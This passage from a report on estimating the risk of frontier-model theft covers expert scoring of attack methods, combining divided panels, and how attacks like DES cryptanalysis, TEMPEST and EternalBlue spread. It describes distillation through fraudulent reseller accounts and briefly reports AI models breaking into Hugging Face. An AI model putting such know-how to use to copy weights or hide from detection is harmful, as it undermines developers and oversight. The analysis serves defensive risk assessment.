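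| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An amateur has about an even chance of tricking someone at an average company, but bribery is likely to work only for attackers at OC3 or above. For the strongest attackers (OC5), 20 of the 38 methods score 5, though parameter extraction and distillation are still among the lower-rated methods.

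The 3 for parameter extraction at OC5 is for an operation by a top intelligence service with up to a billion dollars to spend, against a weakly defended company, where the attacker only had to get something that helped. The score is therefore compatible with a very low probability of recovering complete weights from text answers, and does not mean that the experts gave the attacker an even chance of copying a whole frontier model through its API.

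The distillation scores are harder to interpret because distillation doesn't bring anyone closer to obtaining the original weights. The experts presumably rated the chance of producing a useful imitation, but the definition of success doesn't specify how good the imitation has to be. The most likely distiller, a large AI company with a strong model of its own, also doesn't fit any of the five columns.

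A score of 1 can also understate the risk. When RAND assigned protective measures to security levels, it treated a method as feasible for a class of attacker only if the score was above 1. But a method with a 15 percent chance of success scores 1, and a state that tried it in ten independent operations would have about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Many methods are close to this cutoff. In the published table, nine methods score 1 for every class up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, although the number given is eight in the report's text and about a dozen in its summary.

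### Where the experts agreed and where they differed

Opinions varied little on ordinary hacking, which covers four of the nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining access controls and getting around them. They varied a great deal on physical access, human intelligence, supply chains, and unusual ways into networks and data. The two methods RAND singles out as especially divisive are side-channel attacks and having a large, ready supply of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor and the security community don't yet know about.

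For every kind of attack, the experts agreed more about weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about stronger ones. Similarly, they largely agreed on which defences belong in SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed on the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo rejected both the view that standard industry practice stops the most capable states and the view that those states can get any information they want. Past breaches contradict the first view, and countries are known to have sought some information and failed to get it. Rejecting both views still leaves a wide range of possibilities between them.

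Most experts agreed that nobody could be very sure about the AI-specific methods, which include parameter extraction and distillation. But the views RAND collected on extraction ranged from its being trivial to its being mathematically impossible. Both findings can be true if each expert admitted to being unsure but had a different best guess. An assessor who records only the best guesses, or only that "experts are uncertain", would miss one of these findings.

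Experts who read the same incident reports and attend the same conferences can agree and still be wrong. Their agreement about ordinary hacking deserves more trust than most, because defenders see such attacks constantly. Nevo said there are tens of thousands of examples of OC1 and OC2 attacks every year, fewer at OC3, and too few above that to remove the "huge uncertainty".

### Why they disagree

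RAND reports the disagreements but mostly does not explain them. One likely cause is that experts mean different things by the same word, which calls for a better question. Another is that they have seen different evidence, which they need to share if they are allowed to.

#### Different definitions

Two experts can disagree about whether parameter extraction is feasible and both be right, if one means recovering part of a model and the other means recovering all of it. The expert who calls it trivial may be thinking of the attack that recovered one layer of a commercial model for under $20, while the one who calls it impossible may be thinking of the argument that a limited number of answers cannot determine trillions of bits of weights. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Nevo complained that the field has no standard terms, and that "model inversion" can mean either parameter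 extraction or a very different kind of attack.

The team gave its experts written definitions, but the definition of success was broad enough that experts could still misunderstand it. For example, many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole set of weights through a side channel, because side channels carry so little data. A short decryption key would be easier to leak, and stealing one would also count as success. An expert who forgot that rule could score side-channel attacks much lower than one who remembered it.

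Splitting the question shows how much of a disagreement comes from definitions. These answers are invented, but they show a pattern an assessor might find:

| Question about a commercial model | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider extract its weights? | 90% | 1% |
| Can an outsider recover the final layer if the API reveals full logits? | 95% | 90% |
| Can an outsider recover a part that is useful by itself? | 20% | 3% |
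| Can an outsider recover all the weights from text answers? | 5% | 0.5% |

The two experts' answers to the first question look irreconcilable, but their answers to the second nearly agree. Their answers to the last still differ by a factor of ten. That disagreement is real, and they can now discuss it in terms of the obstacles an attack would have to overcome.

#### Secret knowledge

Some experts know about attacks that others have never heard of. RAND found that even some senior security specialists did not know about certain offensive tools or assumed they could not work, especially tools that only states use. Such gaps can last more than a decade. Academics publicly discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by 1974, when the US National Security Agency already knew about it. In 1980, an academic cryptographer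 who had read all the published research could still have wrongly rated such an attack infeasible.

Experts disagree more about stronger attackers, and they disagree most about subjects that academics rarely study. This could be because some experts have secret knowledge that others lack, or because evidence is scarce and experts are guessing. The published results don't show how each profession answered, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

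An organiser can ask each expert whether an estimate relies on information the expert can't discuss, and report those estimates separately. If the experts with access to secrets agree with each other and differ from everyone else, that is a reason to move towards their view, but not a conclusive one. Nobody else can check their reasons, and someone who spent a career on successful operations may overestimate how often operations succeed.

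#### Total cost and marginal cost

People often judge an attack by its price, which RAND warns can lead them to underestimate states. An expert might reason that a flaw in a popular web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, so only an attacker with that much to spend could use one. But states develop such capabilities in advance and use them many times, so each additional operation costs them far less than building the capability did. Experts' estimates could also differ if some price the whole programme and others only the next operation.

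Suppose an intelligence service spends $20 million developing a capability, and each use then costs $20,000. An expert who assigns the full $20 million to a single operation gets $20.02 million, about twice the budget of an OC4 operation. An expert who counts only the added cost of one use gets $20,000, a negligible sum for such a service. If the service used the capability 100 times, the average cost per use would be $220,000.

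The marginal cost is the right figure for judging whether a service that already has the capability would use it against one more target. But the $20,000 estimate omits the risk that each use will alert the defender, who may then fix the flaw and make the capability worthless. If that risk is 5 percent and a replacement would cost another $20 million, the expected loss is $1 million, which raises the marginal cost to about $1.02 million. A service might accept that cost for a frontier model but not for a minor target. The total cost is the better guide for an actor that would have to start from nothing, such as most companies.

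States can also get zero-days without paying for the research. Nevo pointed out that China requires researchers and organisations with a presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them on to its offensive cyber organisations. Experts who agree on a flaw's open-market price could therefore still disagree about what it costs China.

#### Different backgrounds and priorities

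Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts' views on protecting know-how differed by profession. Some experts with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that advanced physical measures, such as shielding rooms against stray electronic signals, were necessary or worth the money. Most experts from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The difference may come from secret knowledge, habit, or each group's sense of which attacks are normal. An organiser who invited only one group would have missed this disagreement.

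The same study found that some arguments were about whether strong protection for know-how was worth the expense and disruption, rather than about feasibility. Experts who wanted the protection generally accepted that it would be expensive and disruptive, and those who stressed the disruption generally accepted the need for security. In 2024, too, the most controversial measures were those that would slow down research. If an organiser asks "is this measure necessary?", the answers will mix a judgement about attackers with a judgement about what a company should give up. It is better to ask for the chance of theft with and without the measure, and to leave the decision about adopting it for later.

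### Combining the answers of a divided panel

Imagine that five experts put the chance of a successful theft at 5 percent and five others put it at 95. The average is

$$\frac{5 \times 5 + 5 \times 95}{10} = 50 \text{ percent}$$

which none of them believes. On a five-point scale it becomes a 3, exactly like the score from ten experts who all said 50 percent.

Someone who had to place a single bet, and found both groups equally credible, could reasonably use the average. But ten experts who all say 50 percent think the outcome depends on chance, or on details nobody can know beforehand, while the divided panel disagrees about how the world works, and half of it is badly wrong. When a panel is divided like this, it may be worth paying for a test that shows which half is wrong, such as hiring a skilled team to attempt the theft, before spending a large sum on protection.

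The median is no better. It is also 50 percent for this panel, and if an eleventh expert gave any answer between 5 and 95 percent, that answer would become the median.

For rare events, even the choice of average matters. If one expert says 0.1 percent and another says 20 percent, the ordinary average is about 10 percent. An alternative is to convert each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiply the two odds, take the square root and convert back, which gives about 1.6 percent. The ordinary average stays high as long as anyone on the panel is worried, while the alternative gives more influence to an expert who is confident that the event won't happen. Neither method is right in every case, so a report on a divided panel should state which one it used and, if possible, publish the individual answers.

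RAND's table gives only the combined scores. Expert opinions on parameter extraction ranged from one extreme to the other, so the score of 3 for parameter extraction at OC5 may well reflect disagreement more than consensus.

#### From one operation to many

Each score describes a single operation. Several attempts have a better chance of success than one, though how much better depends on whether they can fail for the same reason.

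Suppose each operation has a 30 percent chance. If ten operations are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

If all ten operations depend on the same flaw, and the flaw alone determines whether they work, they all succeed or all fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 30 percent however many there are. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the flaw exists, and an operation that exploits it succeeds half the time. A single operation still has a 30 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 60 percent. It can't go higher than that because every operation fails if the flaw doesn't exist.

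| What the operations have in common | One operation | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 97% |
| A flaw that may exist (60%) and then works half the time | 30% | 60% |
| A flaw that determines every result | 30% | 30% |

An assessor who extends an estimate for one operation to several should therefore ask what the operations have in common. Attempts by ten teams using different methods are closer to independent than ten attempts by one team using the same method. Attempts can also affect each other, because attackers learn from failures, as do defenders who notice them.

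The divided panel raises the same problem, because its members disagree about something that all the operations have in common. If everyone says 50 percent and the operations are independent, ten attempts are almost certain to produce a success (99.9 percent). If half the panel is right about 5 percent or the other half is right about 95, the chance is

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.95^{10}) + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.05^{10}) \approx 0.70$$

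The two panels' estimates have the same average for one operation but lead to very different forecasts for ten. An assessor who uses only the average will overestimate the danger from repeated attempts.

Nevo's best-known calculation has the same weakness. Nevo asked listeners to imagine a chief executive who is 98 percent confident in each of 50 employees with full access to the weights. The chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 percent. Nevo called the estimate somewhat simplistic. It treats the employees as independent, but the executive's doubts may be mostly about something they share, such as whether the company's background checks work. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the checks work and each employee poses a risk of 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that they don't and each poses a risk of 19.1 percent. The average risk per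 person is still 2 percent, but the chance of a leak falls to about 14 percent. Nevo's conclusion that fewer people should have full access still holds, but the 64 percent figure is much less certain.

### Other ways to collect estimates

Organisers of expert panels have tried to reduce two problems. People defer to confident or senior colleagues, and some experts judge probabilities much better than others.

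#### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, deals with the first problem by keeping the experts anonymous. Each expert sends in an estimate with reasons. The organiser circulates a summary, the experts revise their answers in private, and this repeats for a few rounds. Experts can change position without embarrassment, and nobody knows whether an argument came from someone famous.

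The 2024 scoring had rounds of feedback like a Delphi study, but it ended with open discussion in person. Open discussion lets experts clear up misunderstandings quickly, which is valuable when the problem is definitions. It also favors whoever argues best, which especially disadvantages experts who can't reveal the grounds for their estimates.

The evidence for Delphi is moderately good. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared it with other methods. Delphi groups beat a simple combination of separate individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and many of the experiments used students rather than specialists. Delphi also encourages agreement, so an organiser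 should check whether later rounds produced new reasons or only narrowed the differences between estimates.

#### Weighting experts by tested calibration

Another approach, Cooke's classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organiser adds questions from the same field whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. Experts answer with ranges, and the method rewards good calibration, meaning that an expert's 90 percent ranges contain the truth about nine times in ten. It also rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the truth by giving a range too wide to be useful.

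For example, one expert's ranges might contain the answer to nine of ten test questions and another's to only four. If the first puts the chance of theft at 10 percent and the second at 60, equal weights give 35 percent. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 60 = 20 \text{ percent}$$

Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weighting on 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. They set the weights using some of the test questions and checked the results on the others. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting was more accurate on the held-back questions.

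Experts are difficult to calibrate on model theft. An organiser could ask them how many software flaws attackers exploited last year, or how long intruders in a published set of breaches went undetected. Good answers would be evidence that an expert understands ordinary intrusions and handles uncertainty well. They would be weaker evidence of the same expert's judgement about secret state operations, because hardly any public answers exist to test it against. Calibration is therefore more useful for the attacks on which experts already agree than for those on which they disagree most.

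#### Newer studies

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues changed the design for their 2026 report on know-how. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in May 2025 and ten by correspondence. Two weeks before the workshop, the team sent participants worksheets for rating attacks and defences. It also interviewed eight experts individually for about 45 minutes each. Collecting ratings before the discussion keeps the group from influencing them, and comparing them with later answers can show who changed position and why.

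One weakness was that experts could give only one of two answers on each method's feasibility. The team then combined these answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A yes-or-no answer doesn't record how likely an expert thinks an attack is to work. If experts answered yes to anything more likely than not, all 20 would say yes to an attack they gave a 55 percent chance and no to one they gave 45 percent. The share who say yes measures agreement, so an assessor should not read it as the probability that an attack works.

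For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical AI reliability and security research, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area, they judged whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Respondents rated eight areas as very important but not tractable on that budget. These included access control, the management of keys that protect weights, and confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even while the model is running.

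These answers suggest that some of the main protections against weight theft need more money or time than a typical research grant provides. They do not show how likely the respondents thought theft was. Each area also received few ratings, about five on average (546 assessments across 105 areas). Several of the highest-ranked areas had only three or four, so one person could have changed those areas' rankings. About nine in ten invitees did not take part, and those who did may have cared more about the subject.

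Nobody appears to have published a large survey in which respondents directly estimate how likely each route to copying a model is to succeed. An assessor who needs an estimate before one exists can question a small panel of perhaps ten experts from different professions. Each expert would first answer the same precisely worded question alone, giving a probability and a range, and say what evidence would change the answer. The experts would then discuss their reasons and answer again in private. The assessor would publish both sets of numbers with each expert's professional background, so that readers could see whether the experts had learned something from the discussion or had only moved toward agreement.

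## Projecting how attacks improve and spread after discovery

Expert estimates describe what attackers can do when the experts answer. A developer may need years to build a strong defence, so an assessor also has to judge how the threat will change in the meantime. Forecasters often reduce this to a single date, such as the year in which "someone" will be able to copy a model through its API. But the first intelligence service to master an attack may be decades ahead of the first amateur, so a forecast should say which of four events it means:

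- Secret discovery: someone finds the attack and tells few people or none.
- Public discovery: anyone who follows the field can learn that the attack exists and roughly how it works.
- Improvement: the attack becomes cheaper or faster, or works on more targets.
- Packaging: someone turns the attack into a tool or service that people can use without understanding it.

Attacks don't always go through these events in order, and many never reach the last one.

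| Precedent | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Improvement | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers | By 1974 | 1990 | Several papers soon after | None known against its most famous target |
| Electronic emissions that leak secrets | 1943 | 1985 | Better receivers | Cheap enough for amateurs some years later |
| Attack on an early SIM-card algorithm | Unknown | 1998 | By 2002 | By 2004 |
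| EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers | Before 2017 | 2017 | Not needed | Leaked ready to use |

### Discoveries that stayed secret

IBM's engineers knew about differential cryptanalysis when they designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became a US national standard in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an insider's account. The team strengthened DES against the technique but, after discussions with the NSA, did not explain its design. Doing so would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and so reduced the United States' lead over other countries. Sean Murphy, an academic, published the method in 1990, 16 years after IBM's team knew it.

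The fact that equipment leaks revealing emissions stayed secret even longer. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified NSA history, a researcher at a Bell laboratory noticed during the Second World War that an encryption machine caused spikes on an instrument across the room, and that the spikes revealed the message it was encrypting. The US Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this in the field, so Bell's engineers set up about 80 feet from a Signal Corps code room, recorded signals for an hour, and recovered about 75 percent of the text within a few hours.

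The Army then told commanders to guard a zone around their equipment and did little else. After the war the staff dispersed, the Army destroyed or scattered the files, and people apparently forgot the problem until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951, on the same model of machine. Other countries may have known too, since in 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, although teleprinters gave off less of it. The public first saw a demonstration in 1985, as Kuhn recounts in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*.

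These lags of 16 and 42 years show that a long lag is possible, but not how common it is, so their average would be a poor estimate for AI. We know about the two cases only because the secrets eventually came out and someone documented the earlier discovery. Secrets that nobody has revealed are missing from the record, as are many that lasted only a few months.

Private companies now make secret discoveries as well. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to weaknesses in encryption methods that parts of the internet rely on. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that they had told the US government and were keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. But the two companies apparently made their discoveries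 within months of each other, which suggests that a third company or an intelligence service could do the same. The companies also note that laboratories outside the United States are doing research.

### How long software flaws stay secret

For ordinary software flaws, an assessor has better evidence than anecdotes. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 zero-day exploits, or programs that take advantage of zero-days. The data came from a private group of researchers, which the study calls BUSBY.

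| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average time a flaw stayed secret after BUSBY found it | 6.9 years |
| Shortest-lived quarter | Up to 1.5 years |
| Longest-lived quarter | More than 9.5 years |
| Share that others found and disclosed within 90 days | 0.9% (median) |
| Share that others found and disclosed within a year | 5.7% (median) |
| Share that others found and disclosed over all 14 years | 40% |
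| Time from finding a flaw to a working exploit | 22 days (median) |

The shares in the table differ so much because they cover different periods. People can therefore cite the same data to argue that rivals rarely find the same flaws (0.9 percent) or that they often do (40 percent). Ablon and Bogart make this point, and complain that people in the debate seldom say which period they mean.

The low yearly rate makes a stock of flaws very durable. Suppose an intelligence service holds ten flaws, and each has a 5.7 percent chance of becoming public within a year. If the chances are independent, the service will lose at least one with a probability of

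$$1 - 0.943^{10} \approx 0.44$$

but it will almost never lose all ten. In practice the chances are not independent, because the discovery of one flaw often leads researchers to similar ones nearby. Even so, a developer shouldn't expect the strongest attackers to run out of ways in just because software companies keep fixing flaws.

These numbers are a less certain guide to a state's stockpile. They come from one group, BUSBY, which withheld some of its exploits from 2014 onwards because they were too sensitive. The main analysis of lifetimes used 127 exploits. Flaws that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so a different source might have given a very different answer. The study also measured how often the public found the same flaws as BUSBY. Two rival states might find the same flaws more often than that, because they look for similar flaws in similar ways, or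 less often, because neither needs many flaws in the same product. In the panel slides *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues), Ablon described the public research on zero-days as sparse.

All the data also predate AI systems that can search for flaws. If flaws become public at a steady rate, doubling that rate halves their average life from 6.9 years to about 3.5.

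### From an expert's attack to a common tool

Early mobile networks used an algorithm called COMP128 to check that a SIM card was genuine. Each card held a 128-bit secret key, and anyone who learned the key could clone the card. In 1998, researchers showed how to recover the key in about eight hours with 150,000 queries to the card, according to *IBM Researchers to Unveil Crack in Cellphone Security*, a 2002 press report. The report announced a new attack that took one or two minutes. Its inventors, Rao, Rohatgi and colleagues (2002), report in *Partitioning attacks* that it needs as few as eight queries.

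The number of queries needed fell by a factor of almost 19,000 in four years, but the IBM researchers' attack used a side channel as well as the card's answers, while the 1998 attack used only the answers. Progress without a side channel was slower. *A3/A8 & COMP128* (Brumley, 2004) describes an attack that needed about 20,000 queries and less than an hour, a seven- or eightfold improvement on the 1998 attack.

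Someone had built this slower attack into a program, which a speaker demonstrated at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2004. The program's users needed a SIM card and some patience, but not IBM's expertise in measurement. The best attack in the research literature can therefore be thousands of times faster than the best attack available to an amateur, and a forecaster who tracks only the research literature will misjudge when amateurs become dangerous.

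The SIM-card industry had some time to react, and by 2002 manufacturers were already shipping cards with newer versions of the algorithm, which they said nobody had broken. These protected new customers but not people who still carried old cards.

EternalBlue reached unskilled attackers much faster because the NSA had already packaged it as a tool for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and about four weeks later the WannaCry attack used it to lock hundreds of thousands of computers and demand payment. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry, but ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue, for example to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, but the victims had not installed it.

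Attacks do not always improve after discovery. Coppersmith writes that the published differential attack on DES was infeasible in practice because an attacker with access to the target machine would have had to make it encrypt about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ chosen messages. IBM had designed DES to resist this kind of attack. Cheaper equipment can also make an attack more accessible without better methods. Kuhn notes that only a well-funded spy agency could once afford the receivers needed to read a modern screen from a distance, and that falling hardware prices put them within reach of amateurs.

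### How far the precedents apply to copying a model

#### Distillation

Distillation has gone through at least three of the four events, and possibly all four. The count is uncertain because nobody kept the basic method secret for long, and researchers have published on it for more than a decade. The experiments described earlier show how much its results improved between 2023 and 2025.

Anthropic describes commercial services that buy access to Claude and other leading models and resell it to customers whom the developers refuse to serve. An AI company that wants answers from a rival's model therefore no longer needs staff who know how to get them. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot. Anthropic found no single account or platform whose closure would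 shut down such a network.

But the resellers provide only the answers, and the buyer still has to use them to train a better model. This explains why the known distillers are AI companies and not amateurs. An assessor can expect distillation to spread to more AI companies as long as the resellers stay in business.

An amateur can skip all this if somebody publishes the result, as DeepSeek did with the smaller models that it distilled from R1.

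#### Weight theft

Stealing model weights takes a series of methods, some of which have been public for decades while others may exist only inside an intelligence service. EternalBlue is the closest precedent for how such methods spread. It shows that a leak can give much weaker attackers a state's tool within weeks. In RAND's terms, a method that only OC5 actors could use may suddenly become available to OC3 actors. If a fix exists, a developer that installs it within days would be far less exposed than WannaCry's victims were.

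Stolen weights can also spread. Cloning one SIM card doesn't help anyone clone the next, but once a thief publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to steal them. As the LLaMA leak showed, one person with a copy can do this on a message board. The time between the first theft and general availability could be a few hours, or many years if the thief is an intelligence service that keeps the weights to itself.

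#### Parameter extraction

Nobody has published a method for extracting all of a frontier model's parameters, so there is no known method yet to improve or package into a tool. An intelligence service might have an unpublished one, as the NSA did for attacking ciphers in the 1970s, but an assessor should assign that possibility its own small probability and not treat it as a reason to expect a tool.

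Suppose an assessor gives a 5 percent chance that someone will publish a working method for extracting a whole commercial model from text answers by the end of 2028. If there were then a 30 percent chance that others would make it affordable for a large company in that time, and a 20 percent chance after that of a packaged tool, the chance of a tool by the end of 2028 would be

$$0.05 \times 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.003$$

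or 0.3 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but someone who used the 5 percent for all three events would overestimate the threat from amateurs by a factor of about 17.

#### The size of the secret

The history of cryptography is a poor guide to parameter extraction mainly because the secrets were so small. A DES key has 56 bits and a COMP128 key has 128. A model with 10 trillion bits of weights is about 78 billion times as large as the SIM card's key. The IBM attack learned 16 bits of the key per query. At the same rate, an attacker would need

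$$\frac{10^{13}}{16} = 6.25 \times 10^{11}$$

queries to learn the model's weights, or 625 billion. At 640,000 queries a day, the average pace of the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has reported, this would take about 2,700 years. A model's answer is much longer than a SIM card's and might reveal more than 16 bits, and an attacker might not need every bit, so the real minimum could be far lower. Still, no improvement like the one from 150,000 queries to eight is possible when the secret itself takes billions of bits to write down.

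How hard a secret is to extract depends on whether the designers prepared for the attack, as well as on the secret's size. IBM's researchers got a key from a SIM card in eight queries, while the attack on DES needed more than a hundred trillion messages to find a key less than half as long. DES was hard to attack because its designers knew the technique and prepared for it. Neural networks have no such protection, so on this point the comparison with ciphers makes extraction look harder than it is.

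The precedents differ from model copying in other ways as well:

- A cipher can stay in service for many years, as DES did, so even a slow attack on it may be worth the wait. A developer may replace a model within a year, and an extraction method that takes longer than that yields only an old model.
- Someone who reads a machine's emissions has to be near it, and leaves no trace in its records. A customer who queries a model can be on another continent, but the developer can log every request.
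- The owner of a SIM card can query it at home for as long as it takes. A developer can limit queries, or close the account.
- WannaCry spread because each owner had to install Microsoft's fix. The developer of a model can change its API once and protect the model from every customer at the same moment.

The last two differences suggest that an attack through an API would be harder to package than the SIM-card attack was, because a working tool could become useless within a day. Neither difference protects the model once an attacker has the weights.

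### How much AI speeds things up

AI could affect each of the four events, but so far the evidence for each is of a different kind.

#### Finding flaws

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had entered the public record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled too. But developers can fix flaws that are in the public record. The same searches that add to a state's stock of zero-days also find flaws it already holds, and the net effect depends on who searches harder and how quickly developers install fixes.

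AI has also started to overturn researchers' beliefs about which calculations are hard. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, a leading approach to protecting data from future quantum computers. A group of cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks earlier assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack is far from practical against the current US standards because it would need a large quantum computer and far more than $2^{1000}$ operations, many more than older attacks need. But the group expects it to improve soon. The assessment also mentions separate attacks that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how much computing certain problems require.

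One of the two main arguments against parameter extraction is that nobody knows how to calculate the weights from the answers. That is now a weaker reason for confidence, because an AI system might find a way. The other argument, that the answers don't contain enough information, is as strong as before, because no method can recover information that isn't there. An assessor who relies mostly on the first argument should now revise the estimate more often.

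#### Improving known attacks

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure progress in factoring against a public list of challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, as Gudipati (2026) records in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help and posted the factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

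Two records in 16 days after more than six years looks like a sudden leap. A standard approximation for the computing that the best published method needs to factor a number $n$ is

$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln n)^{1/3}\,(\ln \ln n)^{2/3}\right)$$

It leaves out smaller terms, so it is only good for rough comparisons.

| Size of number | Factored | Computing needed, relative to 829 bits |
|---|---|---|
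| 829 bits | February 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 6.7 |
| 2,048 bits | Not yet | About 230 billion |

The second record therefore took roughly seven times as much computing as the one from 2020, a small increase given how much more powerful computers became over that period. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis used idle graphics processors, and that ordinary computers still cannot factor the 2,048-bit numbers that protect much of the internet. The AI systems adapted existing software and did not find a new way of factoring, but they reduced the amount of skilled human work that a record required. The old record may have lasted so long partly because few people were willing to do that work.

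The same could happen with published attacks on neural networks. Many exist only as research code for small examples, and an AI system that can rewrite such code for larger machines might extend them quickly. Faster software would not, however, remove the hardest obstacles to parameter extraction, which are the model's depth and how little of the model a customer can see.

#### Replacing skilled people

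The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the most direct evidence that AI can hack into an organization. It is weaker evidence that AI could steal a closed model, because Hugging Face exists largely to share models, and a company guarding a secret model should be harder to steal from.

An AI system that can break into networks also packages attacks for less skilled users. People using ordinary hacking tools have to choose the right tool and work out what to do when it fails, but an AI system could do both for them. If such systems become widely available without effective safeguards, the delay between improving an attack and packaging it could almost disappear.

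How much this reduces the cost of an attack depends on what the money buys. In this invented example, AI makes skilled labour 90 percent cheaper and changes nothing else:

| | Break-in that depends on skilled staff | Distillation that depends on answers and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Everything else | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Total before | $5 million | $5 million |
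| Total after | $0.95 million | $4.55 million |

The cost of the break-in falls by 81 percent, from an OC4 budget to an OC3 budget, while the cost of distillation falls by only 9 percent. A criminal gang with cheap AI labour would still not match an OC4 attacker in every respect, because it would lack a state's legal cover, intercepted communications and agents. But attacks that rely mainly on expertise are likely to spread faster than RAND's 2024 ratings suggest, and the ratings for those attacks need revising first.

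#### Recording now and reading later

In December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to change their encryption and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read once they could decrypt it (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same tactic could work against model weights. If a developer sends weights between data centres over an encrypted connection, an intelligence service that can record the traffic might decrypt it years later with an attack developed after the recording. The old model's value by then would depend on the thief's aim.

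Saving a model's text answers in the hope of a future extraction method makes less sense. Even the largest known collections are probably far too small to determine the weights, and a later discovery cannot add data to them.

### Whether publishing an attack helps defenders

Researchers who find an attack can influence how it spreads. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing their one-layer attack in 2024, so by the time attackers could read the paper, the method either no longer worked as described on OpenAI's and Google's services or cost more. The paper also showed other providers which combination of features to avoid and made it widely known that a deployed model can leak exact weights.

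Withholding publication would probably not have kept the weakness secret for long, since Finlayson and colleagues found it independently. When two academic teams discover something at about the same time, an assessor should assume that a well-funded third party could have discovered it too.

This case was unusually easy because only a few companies had to act, each could fix the problem on its own servers, and the attack gave a thief little of practical use. Publication is riskier when defenders need a long time to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to new encryption, and other organisations may take longer, so the companies have a reasonable case for withholding the weaknesses they found. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat but researchers expect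 attacks to improve, which is a reason to use the delay well.

Silence also has costs that its supporters tend to leave out. Because IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret, designers elsewhere could not defend against it. Researchers used the technique, or an early form of it, to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. IBM's silence also led many people to suspect that DES contained a hidden weakness, although the secret part of its design actually made it stronger. Suspicion grew in a similar way in December 2026, when the companies and the government confirmed that weaknesses existed but did not say which systems they affected. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the increasingly dire speculation that followed. The emissions story shows that secrecy can even cause defenders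 to lose knowledge they once had.

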